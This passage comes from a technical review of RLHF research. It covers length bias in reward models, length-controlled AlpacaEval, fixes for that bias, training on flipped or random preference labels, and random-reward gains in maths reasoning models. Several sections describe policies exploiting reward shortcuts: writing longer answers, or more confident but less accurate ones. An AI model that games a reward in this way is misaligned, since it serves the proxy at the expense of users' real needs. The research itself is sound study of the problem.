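| Length of the new policy's answers, in tokens | – | 148 | 82 |
| New policy's win rate against standard PPO | – | 57% | 44% |

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, and Singhal and colleagues report no policy trained with it. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed. On Stack, the new policy's answers were 42% shorter than those of standard PPO, and the judge preferred them.

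Another fix added pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question was labeled better than a good answer to a different question. These pairs train the reward model to favor relevant answers, and they cut the correlation with length to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy. The resulting policy beat standard PPO on Stack, tied with it on WebGPT and lost to it on RLCD.

Length was a more useful shortcut for some kinds of preference than for others. The researchers also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness labels, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. PPO with this reward model did not lengthen the answers, although they eventually began to look strange.

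### Did length cause the improvement?

The WebGPT win rates are weaker evidence than they seem that the human labels taught the policy little except to write more.

The judge may favour long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. On Stack, picking the longest of eight answers won 57% of comparisons, about as many as either kind of PPO, so a preference for length could explain all of the results there. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest answers did no better than ordinary ones. The judge's choices on those datasets evidently depended on something besides length, which PPO with the length reward somehow improved. On WebGPT, its answers won 56% of comparisons, while the longest-of-eight answers won 48% despite being longer.

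Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the improvement. A policy can reach a target length by repeating itself, but repetitive text is improbable under the SFT model, so the penalty discourages it. Adding detail lengthens the answer with a smaller penalty. The results without the penalty fit this explanation: answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer but won less often. If so, much of the improvement came from the SFT model's existing ability to write detailed answers. A control trained with random rewards would help to show whether the length target mattered.

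The researchers also chose $L$ themselves, looking for targets that allowed longer answers but not excessively long ones. The formula therefore contains a little human judgment about how long a good answer should be.

Ordinary PPO may also have been at a disadvantage because the models had to stop after 256 tokens. Its answers on WebGPT averaged 230 tokens, so many were probably cut off, while the length-trained policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and usually had room to finish. The same problem affects the balanced policy's success on Stack, where nearly all of the standard policy's answers must have reached the limit. The judge may have favored the other policies partly because more of their answers were finished.

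Most of the rise in reward on WebGPT came from longer answers, but most of the extra length made no difference to the win rate. When Singhal and colleagues rescaled the rewards during PPO, answers fell from 230 to 128 tokens but still won 49% of the judge's comparisons with standard PPO's answers.

The reward models compared with the length formula also had modest accuracy, especially on WebGPT, and starting from a 13-billion-parameter model improved it only slightly. The experiment shows that these reward models added little beyond length, but a better one might have learned more from the same labels.

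### Holding length fixed in the evaluation

If judges favour long answers, one remedy is to estimate what they would have chosen had the answers been equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* does this for a benchmark that compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The method fits a regression to the judge's choices:

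$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general strength of model $m$ and baseline $b$. The middle term depends on the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation $s$, and the tanh function makes each additional token count for less as the gap grows. The last term accounts for instructions that suit one model better than the other. Setting the middle term to zero and averaging over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

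The correction makes the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When the developers told the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. With length controlled, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase was borderline significant (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also prefer longer answers to some extent, so the correction presumably helps because GPT-4's bias toward them is stronger.

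Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places in the new ranking. Models with shorter answers moved up, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. This suggests that some of the apparent progress from RLHF in 2023 and early 2024 came from longer answers, at least on this benchmark.

A length-controlled win rate is an estimate that can be wrong when nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs some long and some short answers from each model. Without both, the estimate depends on extrapolating how the judge would treat answers of a length the model never writes.

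### Taking length out of the reward

Other researchers have tried to stop the reward model from learning to favor length. *ODIN* (2024) gives the model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, so that the policy can train on the quality score alone. This produced better answers at a given length with both PPO and another reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward rose steadily with length among short answers, then levelled off. Their method trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone. It then trains the reward model to rank the labelled pairs correctly while keeping its scores uncorrelated with those predictions.

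On part of Anthropic's HH dataset, the chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of test pairs. As expected, a reward model corrected to stop using length as a shortcut got more of these pairs wrong and more of the others right. Its overall accuracy fell slightly, but policies trained with it had higher length-controlled win rates and wrote shorter answers. By that win-rate measure, the accuracy the original reward model had gained from length did not help the policy.

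Length preferences persist in newer reward models. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.53 between length and reward for a standard reward model trained on Skywork data, and its correction lowered this only to 0.47. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models and found a much smaller average absolute correlation of 0.10 across 64 answers to the same prompt. Squaring the correlations roughly estimates that length accounted for about 52% of the variation in reward among answers to the same WebGPT prompt in 2023, and about 1% in the five newer models. The gap between 0.53 and 0.10 may partly reflect how the two teams measured the correlation, since some prompts call for longer answers and also tend to get higher-scoring ones.

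Removing a preference for length can strengthen a different shortcut. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so checking only that would have missed the problem.

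Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the policy to a new shortcut. The policy will write answers unlike those in the test set, so developers have to examine these too. None of the 30 published corrections in their survey came with enough evidence to rule out a new shortcut. So a higher length-controlled win rate doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reward reflects better content.

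### Stronger models

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent test of whether RLHF can improve chat answers without lengthening them. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with the same Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

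In one version, they multiplied each answer's reward $R$ by a factor that shrinks as the answer grows:

$$\hat R = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length. Subtracting a length penalty, rather than multiplying by one, lets the policy earn reward just by writing less, however bad the answer. In Li and colleagues' tests, this led to very short answers and poor performance. Multiplying avoids the problem because shortening a bad answer adds little to its already small reward. For chat, $\alpha$ was 0.00133, so an answer twice the average length lost only 0.13% more of its reward than one of average length.

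| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1% | 737 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9% | 1,993 |
| GRPO with the length factor | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1% | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2% | 778 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5% | 1,670 |
| GRPO with the length factor | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8% | 765 |

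Arena-Hard uses a language model to judge answers to difficult prompts, and the scores here aren't corrected for length. With the length factor, Qwen3-8B gained 15.6 points while its answers grew by only seven tokens on average, so extra length can't explain the gain. Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the answers and gained slightly less.

Uncorrected win rates can still be misleading. Ordinary GRPO raised the smaller model's Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by six. The reward model used here was one of the five in Fein and colleagues' study, where the average correlation with length was low. Even a weak preference for length can thus have a large effect after hundreds of training steps.

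None of these later studies calculated non-length reward gain or trained a modern model with length as the only reward, so the 2%, 53% and 27% from 2023 have no current equivalents and are best treated as properties of three early reward models. The general warning that RLHF tends to lengthen answers has held up, but the Qwen3-8B results don't fit the stronger claim that length accounts for most of the improvement.

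However, these results don't show that human labels deserve the credit, because people and language models together curated the Skywork reward model's training data, and the judges were also language models. Li and colleagues didn't report how confident or factually accurate the chat policies were, so they could have missed a shift like the one Lamparth and colleagues found.

### From accuracy on human labels to a better policy

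A reward model that predicts human choices more accurately should train a better policy, but few researchers have checked this with human judges. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did so for nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena and a separate set of questions with checkable answers.

The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had it write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and one drawn at random from the ranking became the rejected answer. They trained a separate policy with DPO on each reward model's pairs. They then put all nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where the new policies and three unmodified Llama models received 12,190 votes.

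| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 59.8% | not trained |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 1172 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
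| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 1173 |

The starting model scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The best policy scored 38 points higher, which means it would beat the starting model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, so a reward model that is clearly better than chance may still fail to improve the policy.

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of a policy's Arena score, and they report a correlation of 77% for their benchmark. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The overall accuracies in the table correlate at 0.71 with the scores, but this falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models. Accuracy identified the two best reward models but only weakly predicted the order of the rest.

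Part of the relationship may also reflect style. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, accuracy on human votes predicted the scores slightly less well, while accuracy on the checkable questions predicted them as well as before.

The length rule was more accurate on human votes than three of the nine reward models, and its margin above chance was 59% as large as the best model's. On the checkable questions, it chose the correct answer only 46% of the time, compared with an average of 69% for the best reward model. On one set of programming problems, it was correct 31% of the time. The votes compare answers from different models, so length can help by indicating which model is stronger. Both answers in each checkable pair come from the same model, so length can't help in this way, and the longer answer was more often wrong. Each pair in the DPO training also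 came from a single model.

OffsetBias did slightly worse than the length rule on human votes, but it was right on 64% of the checkable pairs, and the policy trained with it scored 22 points above the starting model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy is too coarse a measure of a reward model because it treats all mistakes as equally harmful, although they affect training differently. A reward model that misjudges which of two chatbots people prefer could still be good at telling one chatbot's better answers from its worse ones.

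Frick and colleagues tested the length rule on the votes but didn't train a policy with it. Adding it as a tenth reward model would have repeated the 2023 experiment with a stronger starting model and human judges.

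## Training on flipped and random preference labels

If preference labels matter, damaging them should make the trained model worse. Researchers test this by reversing a random share of the labels, called the flip rate, while leaving the prompts and answers unchanged. Reward models and policies often lose surprisingly little performance at flip rates of 20% or 30%. Random flips would do limited harm even if the labels were very informative, so a small loss doesn't show that the labels contributed little.

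### Why random flips mostly cancel out

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a researcher reverses 30% of their labels at random. A's share of the labels becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. Its lead over B shrinks from 60 points to 24, but A is still ahead. In general, if a share $q$ of people prefer A and the flip rate is $p$, A's lead is

$$(1-2p)(2q-1)$$

Flipping each preference label with probability $p$ multiplies one answer's expected lead over the other by $1-2p$, so the same answer stays ahead on average as long as $p$ is below 50%. At 50%, the expected lead is zero and the labels are random.

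A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a lead that is $1-2p$ times as large needs about $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many labels for the same certainty.

| Flip rate | Signal left | Labels needed | Clean labels worth as much, per 100,000 flipped ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many | 64,000 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times | 36,000 |
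| 30% | 40% | 6.25 times | 16,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times | 4,000 |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0% | no number is enough | 0 |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels. The proof covers a simplified policy and assumes that the developer knows the flip rate and that the SFT model's answers are varied enough.

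When labels already contain errors, the reductions in signal multiply. If 20% of the labels are wrong, 60% of the signal is left, and then flipping 30% of all the labels reduces it to 24%. A given rate of added flips therefore raises the number of labels needed by the same multiple, however noisy the original data is.

Flips also shrink the reward differences a model learns. If everyone prefers A to B and a fraction $p$ of labels are flipped, the score gap that best fits the labels is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is 2.2 at a 10% flip rate and 0.4 at 40%. DPO multiplies the odds of the better answer by $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and two answers that start out equally likely, the trained policy gives the better one 99% of the time at a 10% flip rate, 94% at 20%, 84% at 30%, 69% at 40% and 50% at 50%. Even with unlimited labels, each 10-point increase in the flip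 rate lowers this percentage by more than the previous one did.

### From clean labels to coin tosses

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested labels ranging from clean to fully random in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained T5-Large with DPO on two tasks: summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in Anthropic's dialogues. For each prompt, the SFT model wrote eight answers, which the researchers paired at random. A reward model 14 times larger, trained on the human labels for each task, then chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers treated these choices as correct, so they could set the flip rate exactly. They also used the reward model to judge the finished policies against the SFT model.

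The experiments tested three kinds of label error. Random errors affect every pair with the same probability. Stochastic errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so they are common when two answers are close in quality and rare when one is much better. Gaussian errors come from adding random noise to each answer's score before comparing the two, to imitate an imperfect reward model.

Below a 30% flip rate, raising the rate by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Beyond 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policies still beat the SFT model more than half the time at a 45% flip rate, but less than half the time with fully random labels. The curve has roughly the shape that the DPO formula predicts, and Gao and colleagues also used a $\beta$ of 0.5.

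The formula doesn't predict a win rate below 50%, since a policy trained on unlimited random labels should stay the same as the SFT model. With a finite dataset, the policy can fit accidental patterns in the labels and drift away from the SFT model, and most such drift probably makes the answers worse.

At the same flip rate, the three kinds of error did similar damage. One likely reason is that none of them consistently favours a particular type of answer. Real reward models make consistent errors, such as overrating long answers, so the Gaussian errors are milder than the errors they imitate.

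Gao and colleagues also tried to reduce the harm from wrong labels. A stronger KL penalty didn't help, and more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made the policies worse. Dropping pairs whose answers were close in quality helped against stochastic and Gaussian errors, even when it removed more than half the data, but not against random errors, which are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. A developer would find this filter hard to copy, because it used the scores of the same reward model that defined the correct labels.

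The fall below 50% is good evidence that DPO needed informative labels to improve these policies, but it doesn't measure everything human choices contributed. The large reward model was trained on human labels. For the dialogue task, the SFT model was trained to imitate the answers people chose, so flipping labels afterwards could not remove the human judgment already in it.

### Why accuracy makes flips look harmless

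Shen and colleagues measured how flipping preference labels affects reward models. They used four datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena, and the safety dataset SafeRLHF) and four starting models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their original accuracy on held-out pairs. Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

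But random guessing is 50% accurate. If a reward model falls from 65% to 58.5%, it keeps 90% of its accuracy but only 57% of its margin above chance, and about a third of the information in bits. The table shows the same calculation for the published range, using two illustrative starting accuracies.

| Share of accuracy kept | If it was 65% before flips | Above-chance part kept | If it was 75% before flips | Above-chance part kept |
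|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78.9% | 51.3% | 9% | 59.2% | 37% |
| 90% | 58.5% | 57% | 67.5% | 70% |
| 95.4% | 62.0% | 80% | 71.6% | 86% |

The lowest figure, 78.9%, is for Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF. Accuracies in the sixties are common on that dataset, so this reward model may have lost nearly everything it had learned.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect the shrinking score gaps, because it counts only which answer scores higher. Shen and colleagues found that the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the flip rate rose. On UltraFeedback, this improved calibration, with the average difference between confidence and accuracy falling from 0.183 to 0.086 at a 30% flip rate. However, a model that predicted 50% for every pair would have a difference of zero.

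The results on dataset size allow a rough check of the flip arithmetic. On HH-RLHF, 10–25% of the pairs were enough to reach 95% of the full dataset's accuracy. A 30% flip rate should be like keeping 16% of the pairs, so it should lower accuracy by about 5%. Accuracy fell by 7–21%, depending on the model. Flipping 30% of the labels thus seems to do more harm than discarding 84% of the pairs, perhaps because a large network can memorise wrong labels instead of averaging them out. SafeRLHF was less redundant and needed at least half its pairs to reach 95% of its full-dataset accuracy.

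A dataset's relevance mattered more than its size on RewardBench. For safety questions, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF were more useful than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. With the number of pairs fixed, choosing pairs of very different answers rather than similar ones often helped the smallest model but made little difference to the larger ones.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported DPO's accuracy at each flip rate in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH data and measured how often the policy's implied reward ranked the chosen answer first.

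| Flip rate | Accuracy | Share of accuracy kept | Above-chance part kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 98% | 90% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 96% | 83% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 92% | 63% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 87% | 38% |

The quality of the policy's answers can fall faster than its accuracy. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. With the original labels, training raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 17.1% to 32.1%. With 20% of the labels flipped, the win rate reached only 25.1%, so the flips removed nearly half of the gain. The labels came from models rather than people, but the arithmetic is the same for any source.

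### Losses that correct for flips

If a developer knows the flip rate, simple algebra can undo its average effect. Let $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair labelled with $y_w$ as the winner. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-p)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - p\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2p}$$

The second term subtracts the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct labels. Dividing by $1-2p$ restores the size of the signal but also magnifies random error, so the correction doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

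They tested it by training GPT-2 Large on 10,000 pairs to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. The corrected loss also reached 0.99 with the flipped labels. By the arithmetic for flipped labels, those 10,000 labels were equivalent to about 400 clean ones, which was evidently enough to teach such a simple preference to a model already trained on movie reviews.

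Wu and colleagues' method, Dr. DPO, doesn't require knowing the flip rate. It gives less weight to pairs whose labels are improbable under the current policy, on the assumption that many of those labels are wrong. At a 40% flip rate, its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 55.2% for ordinary DPO. When GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the dataset's chosen answers, ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0% as the flip rate rose from zero to 40%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. An improvement from adding wrong labels is surprising. It may be partly chance, or the flips may have prevented some overfitting.

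Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose another correction, UDPO. If $\Delta$ is the gap in reward between the chosen and the rejected answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $a = 0$ this is the ordinary DPO loss, which gives the largest gradients to the pairs where the policy's ranking most strongly contradicts the label, and those are often the flipped pairs. A positive $a$ shrinks the gradient toward zero on such pairs and concentrates training on pairs where the policy scores the two responses about equally. Developers don't need to know the exact flip rate, because in theory training still leads to the right answer when $a$ is too high.

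Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with several losses and used GPT-5 to compare each trained model's outputs with the SFT model's. The table gives the win rates at three rates of added label flips.

| Loss | Dialogue, 0% | 20% | 40% | Summaries, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' loss | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
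| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

With 40% of the dialogue labels flipped, UDPO kept 87% of its margin over the SFT model, while ordinary DPO kept 56%. Much of the harm from random flips therefore comes from how the loss treats wrong labels, so developers can avoid it by choosing a different loss. Flipped labels sometimes hurt reward models more. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained as an ordinary reward model on dialogue labels with 40% flipped and used to pick the best of 20 answers, its picks won only 43.9% of comparisons with the SFT model's usual answer.

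The corrected losses also did better on the original labels, without added flips. Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both take this as a sign that the original labels contain errors. Gao and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 20–40% of preference labels disagree with a reference judgment, such as an expert's. But disagreement can also come from differences in taste. UDPO's derivation treats a minority's taste as noise because it assumes that every pair has one answer that everybody should prefer. The losses may also help simply by reducing overfitting.

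### When the mistakes point the same way

Random flips cancel out because they have nothing to do with the content of the answers. Cho and colleagues compared them with flips chosen by answer length to create a "shorter is better" bias. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH data, as Wu and colleagues had done, and included their own method, GAPO. GAPO slightly changes the model's weights to lower the average reward gap in a batch of pairs, then reduces the influence of the pairs whose gap shrinks most.

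| Flip rate | DPO, random flips | DPO, length-based flips | Dr. DPO, length-based flips | GAPO, length-based flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

At a 10% flip rate, DPO kept 92% of its above-chance accuracy when the flips were random and 13% when they depended on length. Accuracy with length-based flips was lower at a 10% flip rate than at 20% or 30%, so differences of two or three points between runs mean little. The gap between random and length-based flips at the 10% rate is much larger, at more than ten points.

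Cho and colleagues don't give the exact rule for choosing which labels to flip, but a rough calculation shows how 10% could be enough. As noted earlier, the longer answer wins only about 52% of the time in HH-RLHF. If the flip rate counts all pairs and every flip turns a win for the longer answer into a loss, flipping 10% lowers that figure to 42%. The slight preference for longer answers becomes a preference for shorter ones that is about four times as strong. DPO can also learn this pattern very easily because its implied reward for an answer is a sum over tokens. Making every token slightly less probable than before therefore lowers the reward of long answers more than that of short ones.

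More labels would reduce the effect of random flips but would make the model learn the length bias more reliably. Dr. DPO's results suggest that a correction can strengthen such a bias. Once the policy has learned to prefer short answers, it assigns low probability to correct labels that favor long answers, so Dr. DPO gives those labels less weight. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO's accuracy fell below chance.

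Human mistakes are often systematic too. For example, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers, and a reward model trained on their labels can learn to reward assertiveness. A reward model's tolerance of random flips therefore doesn't show how it will handle biased annotators. Targeted flips can also improve a model. Reversing the refusal-related labels from Chatbot Arena, for instance, improved safety.

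### Removing suspect labels or reversing them

Developers don't know which labels in an ordinary dataset are wrong. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Some methods use a language model to check the labels, some use reward models, and others apply rules about the quality of the prompts or answers. Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama-3-8B on the cleaned data with DPO, and scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model.

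The most reliable method used a committee of six public reward models. If more than half of them scored the rejected answer higher, the researchers either removed the pair or reversed its label. The table gives the average reward of the resulting policies.

| Dataset | Original labels | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
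| SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

This experiment helps show what human labels add to a model prior because it looks at the pairs on which the two disagree. If the committee were right about most of those pairs, reversing their labels would work better than discarding the pairs. Reversing the labels worked worse than discarding the pairs on all four datasets, and worse than keeping the original labels on three of them. On HelpSteer2, which has human labels, the committee's guesses were a poor replacement for the annotators' choices.

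The annotators' labels on those pairs weren't very useful either, since removing the pairs raised the reward. Yeh and Li inspected 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Neither answer to such a prompt is likely to be good, so a model learns little from the pair whichever answer is labeled as better.

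Anthropic HH is an exception. For the disputed pairs, training on the committee's choices produced a higher-scoring policy than training on the crowdworkers' choices. But the scores also came from a reward model, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the committee. Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o's separate verdicts on 50 prompts from this dataset against those of human judges, and the verdicts largely matched. However, that check covered the policy trained after removing pairs, not the one trained on reversed labels.

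Yeh and Li recommend removing 20–30% of the data for methods that require choosing how much to discard, but the results vary a good deal between datasets. When they used reward gaps to find suspect pairs in UltraFeedback, the average reward fell after they removed 10% of the pairs and kept falling as they removed more. They also point out that nobody knows which labels in these datasets are truly wrong, so a cleaning method's error rate is unknown.

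### Redundant labels or empty ones

A policy might tolerate flipped labels because its labels are redundant, with many of them teaching the same preference. It might also tolerate them because the labels contribute nothing and the improvement comes from the prompts, the answers or further training of any kind. Moderate flip rates can't distinguish these explanations, but fully random labels can, because they would remove the gain only if the original labels had contributed to it. In Gao and colleagues' experiment the gain disappeared, so the original labels were redundant.

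The later experiments with human labels flip at most 40% of them. At that rate, UDPO's policy still beat the SFT model in 85.6% of dialogue comparisons. Without a run on random labels, the results don't show how much of this improvement came from the labels, since some models get better at mathematics even when their rewards are random.

Random flips also can't show whether a cheap prior could have supplied the useful part of the labels, because they weaken every pattern by the same factor, including preferences for long answers and for correct ones. A dataset whose labels depended only on length could produce a similar curve to one labelled by careful experts.

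Even if a policy tolerates a given number of label errors, a cheap prior that makes the same number cannot necessarily replace human labels. A length rule that matches 60% of human labels has, in effect, a flip rate of 40%, but all of its errors favour the longer answer, so they resemble the length-based flips more than the random ones.

Average results can hide how flipped labels affect the learning of rare preferences. A 40% flip rate makes 100,000 labels as informative as 4,000 clean ones, which may be enough to learn that people like lists. If only 300 of those labels concern medical advice, they are as informative as 12 clean labels on that topic.

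## Why random rewards sometimes improve reasoning models

Training can raise a model's score even when the reward carries no information about which answers are good. The clearest cases come from mathematics, where developers often train models without preference labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program gives a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers can replace the program with a coin toss and change nothing else. If the model still improves on average, something other than the information in the reward must be the cause. Preference training could improve a model for the same reasons, so the coin toss is a useful control for judging what labels add.

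Most of these experiments use GRPO, which makes an answer more or less likely depending on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the average for its group. The size of the push is the answer's advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a group of $G$ answers. If four of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With a coin toss, correct and wrong answers both get zero on average. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that such rewards contain no information about correctness. Exchanging the answer key for any other key would leave the distribution of training runs exactly the same.

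### The 2025 result

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems. The table gives the gains after 300 training steps.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
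| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding by coin toss produced 74% as much gain as correct rewards. Reward probabilities of 70%, 30% and even 0.1% still produced gains of 15–20 points, though at different speeds. Never giving a reward had no effect, as expected from the formula.

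By contrast, Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and 10.2 from random ones. On the 2025 AIME, written after the model's training data was collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other reward types changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so small differences mean little.

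### A habit the model already had

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no way to run the code. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, made up the program's output (10.816653826391969), and correctly concluded that the distance was $3\sqrt{13}$. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with about 28% for its answers without code.

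Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that change alone would have lifted the score to about 59%, accounting for ten points of the 21.4-point gain. Shao and colleagues found that 58.3% of the average gain across the different rewards came from problems where the model switched from words to code.

They also produced the habit directly, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15 points without any training, but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. Even putting meaningless Latin placeholder text before each question raised Qwen's accuracy to 68.8%, two points short of what random rewards achieved. The original prompt evidently made the model look much weaker than it was. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to such comparisons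 in general, arguing that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training.

Reasoning in code doesn't explain all of the improvement. Rewarding the Qwen2.5-Math models for avoiding repetition also helped, so several of their existing habits may contribute. None of this explains how a random reward could favour one habit over another.

### Does the update rule favour likely answers?

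Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the part of GRPO and PPO that keeps each update small. For each token, the training objective is

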